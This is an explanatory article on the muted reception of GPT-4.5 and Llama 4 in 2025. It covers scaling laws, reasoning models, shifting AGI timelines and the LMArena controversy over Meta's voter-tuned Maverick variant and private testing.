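# The muted reception of GPT-4.5, Llama 4 and GPT-5, and the 2025 shift in expectations about AGI

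## What people expected of AI at the start of 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released between February and August 2025, disappointed many observers. All three are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write replies to requests. By autumn, many commentators and some forecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, to arrive later than they had expected in January. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that forecasts of AGI arriving soon spread widely through the AI world early in the year, and that sentiment swung "all the way back" in the second half. By December 2026, many of those forecasts had moved earlier again.

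People's hopes for AI in January 2025 depended on two ways of improving models.

### Training and running a model

Training begins with pre-training (the P in GPT stands for "pretrained") (Fortune, 2025). A company runs a very large amount of text through the model, which learns to predict what comes next. For instance, it learns to give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is".

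Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. People can compare pairs of answers, and the company adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer, which helps turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. The company can also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For example, the model attempts a maths problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever produced the right ones.

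Reinforcement learning of this sort produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on the AIME, an exam for top high-school math students in the United States. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74%.

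Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run, excluding the experiments that led up to it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates how compute was divided with the example of a model that had $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. This ratio of 100 to 1 was typical until reasoning models arrived.

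Inference compute is the computation that a finished model uses each time it answers a question. A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference with every answer, which can become expensive. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, highlighted an example from the tests of o3, the reasoning model that followed o1. Running o3 on 400 visual puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle, and it solved 82.8% of them. With roughly 172 times as much compute, it solved 91.5%. OpenAI did not disclose the cost of the second run, but it would have been more than $1 million if the price rose in proportion to the compute.

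### What a whole number in the name promised

Until 2024, companies mainly scaled up pre-training. They relied on scaling laws, which describe how results improve smoothly with more compute, more data and larger models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, illustrated this with invented figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, while a $10 million model might solve 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

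OpenAI's version numbers had roughly followed this ladder. According to Epoch AI, each whole-number GPT used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. On Amodei's invented scale, a hundredfold increase takes a model from 20% to 60%, and he suggested that even a tenfold increase might be the difference between undergraduate and PhD-level skill. The name "GPT-5" therefore gave people a fairly specific reason to expect another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many had expected it as early as November 2023, eight months after GPT-4 came out.

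The hundredfold ratio was only a habit, though. Nothing obliged OpenAI to keep to it, and GPT-5 would in fact break it.

### Trouble with Orion

OpenAI's early work towards GPT-5 produced a model code-named Orion, which it eventually released as GPT-4.5. In November 2024 Bloomberg News reported that Orion had finished an initial round of training in September and missed the company's targets (NDTV carried the story as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*). The model did poorly on coding questions that were not in its training data, and insiders considered it a smaller step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter item from the same period, reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

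Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. The next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, that beat its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant. One explanation was a shortage of new, high-quality human writing to train on and, for Orion, a shortage of computer code in particular. The reports relied on two or three anonymous sources per company, and a Google spokesperson said the company was pleased with Gemini's progress, but similar reports about three competitors are hard to attribute to one failed training run.

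Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI startup Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". Amodei said on a podcast that week that scaling laws were "empirical regularities" rather than laws of the universe. He was willing to bet that they would continue, but was not certain.

On 20 December, Seetharaman (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal story *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* that each big training run for GPT-5 cost about half a billion dollars. The runs had produced a model better than OpenAI's existing ones, but not by enough to justify the cost of operating it. OpenAI had made at least two such runs over more than 18 months, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, PYMNTS's summary of the story. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had expected the model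 by the middle of 2024.

### The case for optimism

On the same day, OpenAI previewed o3, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new reasoning models began the "next phase" of AI (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*). The article's full headline also included the question of whether this was AGI.

OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than earlier models on several difficult tests. One was ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles on which language models had done very badly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% on a set of puzzles that is not fully public, and 87.5% at the high-compute setting. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, noted that earlier GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated", he wrote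 (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI also reported that o3 solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where SiliconANGLE (2024) put the previous best at about 2%. On SWE-Bench, which asks models to fix real faults in open-source software, the top score had been 4.4% a year earlier. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, a forum post whose title reflects the mood, compared that with the 72% OpenAI reported for o3.

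The ARC-AGI result warranted some caution. OpenAI had trained o3 on the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for training, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested.

The prospect of a second thing to scale excited people more than any single score, just as the returns from pre-training seemed to be shrinking. OpenAI had found that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation when answering. Companies had also spent very little on reinforcement learning so far. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and said that raising the spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. In Epoch AI's illustration, a tenfold increase in post-training spending, from $2 million to $20 million, adds only about 9% to the cost of the whole run. Only a few such tenfold increases could be this cheap, but in January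 2025 most of them were still to come.

Inference compute also seemed to have room to grow. When o1 came out, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that it "thinks for seconds" and that the company wanted later versions to run for hours, days or weeks. He argued that higher inference costs would be worth paying for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (*o1*, 2024). *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) describes a widely read post in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen went further. Branwen suggested that a reasoning model's output could be used to train the next model, so that each generation would help produce a better one until models could automate AI research.

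These expectations depended on reinforcement learning improving models beyond the tasks they were trained on. It works most easily where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but most work can't be checked this way. According to Wiblin, people in the industry hoped that skill at checkable problems would carry over to messier ones. They had a precedent in training models to follow instructions, which had generalised surprisingly well across nearly everything users asked for. But OpenAI's own tests of o1 gave some reason for doubt. Human judges strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some ordinary writing tasks.

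### What company leaders said

In *Reflections*, a blog post from early January, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally ..." He also wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, might "join the workforce" in 2025 and noticeably change what companies produce. He gave no date for AGI.

Two weeks later, amid rumours that OpenAI secretly had AGI already, Altman wrote that the company had not built it and would not deploy it the following month. Nolan reports that he told fans to cut their expectations "100x". Brown also warned that many research problems remained unsolved. These posts are hard to read as a retraction, since neither withdrew the claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

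Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was more reserved. In a January 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he said AGI was "probably three to five years away", or 2028 to 2030. He said current models still lacked long-term memory and the ability to plan at several levels, were surprisingly weak in some areas, and could not invent their own scientific hypotheses. His test was whether a system with the information Einstein had could come up with relativity.

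Amodei gave the earliest dates. He thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He was less definite when speaking at Davos that month. According to The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025), he did not know whether it would be 2027 and thought it could plausibly take longer, though probably not much longer. In February, Anthropic stated that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030.

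### One word for several events

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other named level of AI capability, will arrive. Forecasters often summarise theirs with a median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The median can differ from the most likely single year. For example, someone who thinks 2027 is the most likely year can still have a median of 2028, because they place so much of the remaining probability on later years.

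AGI timelines are hard to compare because people often mean different things by "AGI". VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI, superintelligence* (2025) noted that OpenAI defines it as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Hassabis requires all the cognitive capabilities that people have, with consistent performance across them. Bloomberg's reporters required only that AI match humans on "many intellectual tasks". Amodei's wording, which includes "almost" twice, allows exceptions. If a model in 2027 did nearly all desk work better than nearly everyone but never had an original scientific idea, it would fulfill Amodei's forecast but fall short of Hassabis's definition. Different definitions may therefore explain some of the gap between their dates. The same caution applies to the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users were then expecting the first general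 AI system in July 2031.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, proposed a measure in March 2025 that avoids the word. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them. They gave the same tasks to 13 AI models and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people took. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took people 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial testing program took them eight hours.

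Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. That figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs. It also doesn't require high reliability, and horizons at an 80% success rate were about five times shorter. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend held, the horizon would pass a month of human work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. A model with that horizon would not necessarily count as AGI, and the models did much worse on less structured tasks, which are common in real work.

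In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, the best-known short timeline of the year. In its scenario, AI agents speed up AI research so much that AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and far exceeds it by early 2028. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median forecast had already slipped to 2028 and that others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case, faster than about four in five of the futures they thought possible.

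## GPT-4.5 and the claim that larger models had stopped paying off

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented it as a "research preview" of the company's largest model so far. Its post-training resembled GPT-4o's and included none of the reasoning training that had produced o1, so it answered without reasoning first. Developers and subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan could use it at once. Other paying users had to wait at least until the following week because OpenAI was short of chips to run it.

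OpenAI was cautious about GPT-4.5. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*, reported Altman's warning that the model "won't crush benchmarks". In the system card, a safety document released with the model, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", meaning that it was not at the leading edge of what AI can do. The company deleted that line hours later without giving a reason. Two former employees told Kahn that the model had never shown the across-the-board improvement that OpenAI wanted from GPT-5.

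### Thirty times the price

OpenAI charges developers by the token, a piece of text that is usually a short word or part of a longer one. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, so GPT-4.5 was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output.

The total price of a job depended on its mix of input and output tokens. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, had the model summarise an online discussion of 324 comments, which took 25,797 input tokens and 1,225 output tokens. The input cost about $1.93 and the output about 18 cents, for a total of just over $2.10. The same job would have cost about 8 cents at GPT-4o's prices, so GPT-4.5 cost roughly 28 times as much. GPT-4.5 took more than two and a half minutes to produce the summary.

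Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, argued in *On GPT-4.5* that a couple of dollars is close to nothing compared with what a person would charge for the same thinking. He concluded that anyone reading the answers personally should use the best model for the job. That seems right for someone asking a few questions a day, but it doesn't help a company whose software sends a model millions of requests.

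### OpenAI's scores and outside tests

OpenAI published GPT-4.5's results beside those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model that it had released a month earlier.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge, in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
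| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table and quadrupled its score in mathematics. But the much cheaper o3-mini was far ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics and clearly ahead in science. The coding results were mixed, with each of the two models scoring higher on one of the two tests. When OpenAI republished the comparison in April, it reported only 49.3% for o3-mini on SWE-Bench Verified, which would halve o3-mini's lead on that test. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified depend heavily on the prompts and tools used with the model.

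Factual knowledge was GPT-4.5's clearest strength. On SimpleQA it gave a wrong answer 37.1% of the time, against 61.8% for GPT-4o. Its right and wrong answers add up to almost 100%, so it hardly ever declined to answer. It made fewer things up because it had learned more facts, apparently not because it had become better at detecting gaps in its knowledge.

OpenAI also had people compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model. They preferred GPT-4.5 between 56.8% and 63.2% of the time, depending on the kind of request. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30, so 63% on professional questions was a respectable result.

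GPT-4.5 ranked in the middle of the field on outside tests. Aider, a coding tool with a public leaderboard, gives each model 225 programming exercises and one retry on those it fails. GPT-4.5 solved 44.9%, nearly double the 23.1% solved by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It ranked tenth among the entries dated up to launch day, some of which were the same model on different settings. Running the test with GPT-4.5 cost $183.18. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, solved 60.4% for $17.72 with its reasoning switched off.

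METR tried an early version of GPT-4.5 for a week. Its quick estimate of the model's time horizon, which OpenAI included in the system card, was about 30 minutes. METR placed the model between GPT-4o and o1. Soon afterward, it estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes.

### What ten times the compute should buy

In a podcast about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's staff confirmed that each whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase in compute. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* transcribes part of the podcast. Half a step is therefore a tenfold increase, since 10 times 10 is 100. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had tried GPT-4.5 before its release, wrote that it had 10 times the pre-training compute of GPT-4.

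Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the name GPT-4.5 reflected both the compute used and improvements in training efficiency. If efficiency supplied part of the tenfold gain, the number of arithmetic operations rose by less than ten times.

A scaling law relates compute to test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. (OpenAI's preferred test text is its own private code, which it knows isn't on the internet.) The simplest version is a power law:

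L = 2.0 × C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute, as a multiple of the older model's. The starting loss of 2.0 and the exponent of 0.05 are illustrative, not measurements of any OpenAI model. With C = 1, the loss is 2.0. With C = 10, it is 2.0 × 0.89, or about 1.78. Another tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by another 11%, to about 1.59. Each step lowers the loss by the same percentage but takes ten times as much compute as the last.

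A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5% (e^−2.0, because the loss uses natural logarithms). At 1.78 the probability is about 16.8%. In this example, ten times the compute improves the model's predictions by too little to notice in any one sentence. Real gains would be a smaller share of the total loss, because some of what people write is unpredictable however good the model is.

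The formula also has no term for any particular ability. The same fall in loss might come from knowing more obscure facts, following an argument for longer or catching the tone of a joke. According to the podcast, OpenAI could predict the loss in advance, but its researchers said that lower loss led to greater intelligence "magically" and in intangible ways. A company can therefore hit its predicted loss and still be disappointed by the model. Chen's statement that GPT-4.5 performed as projected and the earlier reports that Orion had missed its targets might both be true, if those targets concerned abilities such as coding.

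A gain of this kind is hard to detect in conversation, because the older model already handled most everyday requests well and a user sees one answer at a time. If people prefer GPT-4.5's answers 57% of the time, someone comparing the two models blind would need roughly 200 pairs of answers before that rate differed from 50% by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Few people who posted a verdict that week had made a comparison like this.

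Chen said GPT-4.5 was on the expected curve and that OpenAI was "seeing the same returns" as before, but the company published neither its projections nor the loss. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow tried to check the claim from outside the company, using eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months. The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Because they came out so close together, differences between them should mostly reflect compute rather than better methods. tmychow fitted a line relating their pre-training compute to their benchmark scores, extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute, and found GPT-4.5 on the line or above it.

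Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, reached a similar view using a rule of thumb that, in earlier models, a tenfold increase in training compute had come with a gain of about 10 points on GPQA. GPT-4.5 scored nearly 18 points above GPT-4o.

Neither check is conclusive. Meta trained its models on different data from OpenAI's, and post-training improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which would raise the newer model's scores regardless of its size. Sevilla's comparison also used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train that model. Still, both results count against the idea that the extra pre-training achieved unusually little.

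### "A little bit better" or "a nothing burger"

On the afternoon of the release, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-4.5 "mostly a nothing burger" in *Hot take* and wrote that scaling data and compute "is not a physical law". He had predicted as much, and he pointed out that the model still made things up and made stupid errors. He also cited Grok 3, a very large model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as another expensive run with underwhelming results. In his view, the industry had spent about half a trillion dollars testing the scaling hypothesis and had little to show for it.

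An anonymous expert told the technology site Ars Technica that GPT-4.5 was a "lemon", and Futurism repeated the remark. It spread widely, but it is hard to evaluate because the expert was not named and no argument was given.

Karpathy was more favourable. Two years earlier, he had been at an event where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5 and found surprisingly few convincing examples. Testing GPT-4.5 felt the same to him. "Everything is a little bit better and it's awesome", he wrote, though the improvements were hard to point to. He expected them to appear in knowledge, creativity, analogies and humour rather than in problems that need reasoning.

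He then posted five unlabeled pairs of answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and asked the public to choose between them. GPT-4o won four of the five. TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* (2025) quotes his list of possible explanations, including voters with poor taste, badly chosen examples, too small a sample, and the possibility that he and other admirers were "just hallucinating things". The sample size alone is a serious problem, because even if GPT-4.5 had a 57% chance of winning each round, it would win at most one of five about 11% of the time. The poll is weak evidence that GPT-4o wrote better, though it rules out an obvious, across-the-board improvement in writing.

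Mowshowitz took the poll himself, agreed with the public on all but one pair, and called this a "super disappointing result". His overall review was still fairly warm. He thought GPT-4.5 had better taste, more detailed knowledge and more verbal intelligence than its rivals, and recommended it for some uses, but not for code or hard reasoning. He didn't accept that OpenAI had aimed only for style, and had "no doubt" that the company had hoped for much more. He thought the weak benchmark results should affect people's expectations.

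Some forecasters reacted to GPT-4.5 almost immediately. Eli Lifland, later a co-author of AI 2027, said he would lengthen his timelines if his first impression of the model held up. Kokotajlo said he was lengthening his slightly too, and that the apparent slowdown in gains from pre-training had influenced his move to a median of 2028.

OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as a foundation for reasoning models. Chen told Kantrowitz that a model "can't go in blind and just learn reasoning from scratch", and that it needs knowledge to reason about. If so, the useful test would be to compare a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 with one built on a smaller model. OpenAI had not released a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5, so in February nobody outside the company could check the claim.

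### From one disappointing model to "scaling is over"

The day after the launch, Axios wrote that pre-training "may have hit a wall", but noted that most of the industry still expected gains from reasoning. TechTalks described GPT-4.5 as showing the limits of the scaling laws. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that headlines had already declared scaling dead the previous autumn, and the release seemed to support them. Those who argued that larger models had stopped paying off could now cite a finished product, a much larger model from OpenAI that was disappointing. The same argument returned with GPT-5.

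This inference is much weaker than it looks because GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training. People compared it with o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, which all did. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a company reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the saving varies from one test to another. If so, a model with ten times the pre-training compute and no reasoning training should perform about as well as a smaller reasoning model, and worse in mathematics, where the new methods helped most. That is close to what happened. The result shows that OpenAI had found another way to improve models, but not that scaling up pre-training had stopped working.

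Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't combine a larger model with reasoning training because such training needs a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a larger model, and competition left OpenAI little time. A critic can reply that this partly supports the case against larger models. If a model is too expensive to finish training properly, or too slow for users to wait for its reasoning, then its size has practical drawbacks that no scaling law accounts for.

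The critics' best evidence comes from other models without reasoning training. On Aider's test, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 51.6% of the exercises, and DeepSeek's V3 solved 48.4% for a total of 34 cents. Both beat GPT-4.5, so its lack of reasoning training can't explain its lower score. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he thought OpenAI regarded losing to Anthropic's smaller model at coding as "a big disaster". These results show that good data and careful post-training can outweigh a large difference in size, at least in coding. But they don't show how well a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have done if OpenAI had trained it with the same care.

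The "ten times the compute" figure compares GPT-4.5 with the GPT-4 of March 2023, which hardly anyone was still using. tmychow argues that the many improved models released in between hid most of the gain, because users compared GPT-4.5 with the latest GPT-4o. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* judged it likely that OpenAI had trained the newest GPT-4o partly on GPT-4.5's output, a technique called distillation. If so, the cheaper product already had some of the benefit of the bigger training run. That would also fit a later result on Aider's leaderboard, where GPT-4o's late March version solved 45.3% of the tasks, slightly more than GPT-4.5, for about a ninth of the cost.

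Price added to the confusion, because "not worth 30 times as much" is easily mistaken for "no better". GPT-4.5 could be an improvement and still a bad purchase for most developers. Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer before Chen, made this distinction. He wrote that o1 being better on most problems showed that "pre-training isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025", but that pre-training would become attractive again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

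Data is still a concern, because scaling laws assume that a company can keep adding text as it adds compute. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, had told a research conference in December 2024 that the field had "achieved peak data", since "there's only one internet". OpenAI staff said in the podcast that they had mainly lacked compute up to GPT-4, but that data had become the tighter limit in some respects with GPT-4.5. They expected to get around this by getting models to learn more from the same text, through a series of gains of 10% or 20% each. Without those gains, returns could flatten even though the scaling law was correct.

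Chips were also a limit. OpenAI had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several data centres because no single one was large enough. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, at the start of 2025, and another full step up in scale would have occupied around half of them for three months. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. This would have held back larger runs in 2025 whether or not they were still worthwhile, so their absence is poor evidence about the returns from larger models.

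The evidence best fits McGrew's narrower claim that, in early 2025, OpenAI gained more from spending an extra dollar on reasoning than on model size. OpenAI's later choices, including the smaller training run for GPT-5, are consistent with this. The stronger claim, that size had stopped helping at all, is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.5 beating GPT-4o on every test in OpenAI's table.

### Withdrawal

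OpenAI had said at launch that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers for long because of the cost. On 14 April, less than seven weeks later, it announced in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that it would remove the model from its developer interface on 14 July 2025. The reason was GPT-4.1, which the company said was as good or better "on many key capabilities" and much cheaper and faster. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, about 1/37 and 1/19 of GPT-4.5's prices. OpenAI also needed the computing capacity to build future models, as it had explained in February.

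Like GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 had no reasoning training, but it solved 54.6% of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5, the older model, scored higher on GPQA (69.5% to 66.3%) and on OpenAI's hardest internal test of following instructions (54.0% to 49.1%).

Some developers were sorry to lose it. One wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* that they hadn't minded the delays and would have paid more. OpenAI told VentureBeat that individual users could still choose GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT's menu.

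## Llama 4 and the disputed leaderboard score

On Saturday 5 April 2025, nine days before OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from developers, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, publishes the parameters of its Llama models so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training.

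| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Experts | Longest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16 | 10 million tokens |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128 | 1 million tokens |
| Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 16 | not stated |

All three use a design called a mixture of experts, which splits parts of the network into sections ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. In Maverick, each token goes to one expert that all tokens share and to one of 128 others. Running Maverick requires holding all 400 billion parameters in memory, but each token uses only 17 billion of them, so the model needs little computation for its size.

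Meta claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o on a wide range of tests and roughly matched DeepSeek's V3 at reasoning and coding. It also claimed that the unfinished Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several maths and science tests. But Behemoth was not a reasoning model, and the newsletter article *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* noted that it trailed o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The dispute arose from Meta's claim that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had a popularity rating of 1417 on LMArena.

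### How votes become a rating

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where people compare AI models. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports players. The method gives each AI model a score, choosing the set of scores that best fits all the votes. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents.

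Only the gaps between ratings carry information. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected chance of winning a vote between them is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If two models have the same rating, each has a 50% chance of winning. With a gap of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, so the higher-rated model's chance is 1/1.56, or 64%. The formula also applies to models that have never been compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, A has a 76% chance against C. The 70-to-30 preference for the original GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 corresponds to a gap of about 147 points.

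Nobody checks whether the winning answer is correct, so a company can raise a model's rating either by making the model more useful or by making its answers more appealing to someone who reads them quickly.

### A different Maverick

The experimental version of Maverick scored 1417 and ranked second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison (2025) reported the ranking on launch day in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction. He had missed the word "experimental" in Meta's announcement, and the ranking belonged to a model that Meta had not released. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, found that a chart on Meta's download site used the same unreleased model, "optimized for conversationality". He called the chart's results "fake", as VentureBeat reported, though he thought the downloadable Maverick was "quite smart".

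On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to voters. LMArena also said it was changing its own rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the published answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted than those of rival models, with frequent emoticons. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter complained that the answers nearly always opened by praising the question and could run to 1,000 words when the question was simple.

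When LMArena adjusted its ratings for length and formatting, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth. That was still a high position, but the adjustment doesn't necessarily remove the effect of flattery or jokes.

LMArena then tested the downloadable version of Maverick. By 12 April it ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o and two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. By the end of the month it was 35th. These ranks make the model look worse than it was, because many models had nearly equal ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a favourite of programmers, ranked below the older Qwen 2.5 on the same list.

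Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg* at the end of April that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top of LMArena, and that the released version had no such tuning. He argued that such benchmarks were easy to game and that Meta cared more about what people valued in its products. His view of LMArena is reasonable, but Meta had advertised its rating there three weeks earlier.

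### Twenty-seven private entries

Besides the tuning of one model for voters, private testing was also a problem. LMArena let companies test unreleased models anonymously and did not publish results for models they never released. Singh and colleagues sampled the site's contests from January to March 2025 and found 27 private models from Meta, all in March. The total was 43 when they included LMArena's separate image leaderboard.

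Testing many models privately can inflate a company's rating even if the models are equally good. Each model's measured rating depends partly on which visitors and requests it happens to get, so a company that keeps only the top scorer will tend to pick a lucky one.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a small model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models fell between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models fell between them.

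LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that a company can benefit from such noise. LMArena was more convincing when it disputed the size of that benefit. One passage of the study puts the simulated gain at around 100 points for ten variants, and another puts it at around 50 points for twenty. LMArena said such figures depended on how much variation the study had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

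A rough calculation suggests the effect was fairly small. The margins of error in the identical-copy experiment imply a typical error of about 11 points. Among 27 equally good models with errors of that size, the luckiest would score around 22 points too high on average, which raises its predicted share of votes against an equally good model from 50% to about 53%. That could move a model up several places where many models have similar scores. But Meta's variants may not have been equally appealing to voters, in which case private testing would also have helped the company find the most appealing one.

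Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its business. According to The Decoder, LMArena's operators also argued that helping companies match people's preferences is "a positive thing". This holds only if the company releases the model people preferred, which Meta didn't do.

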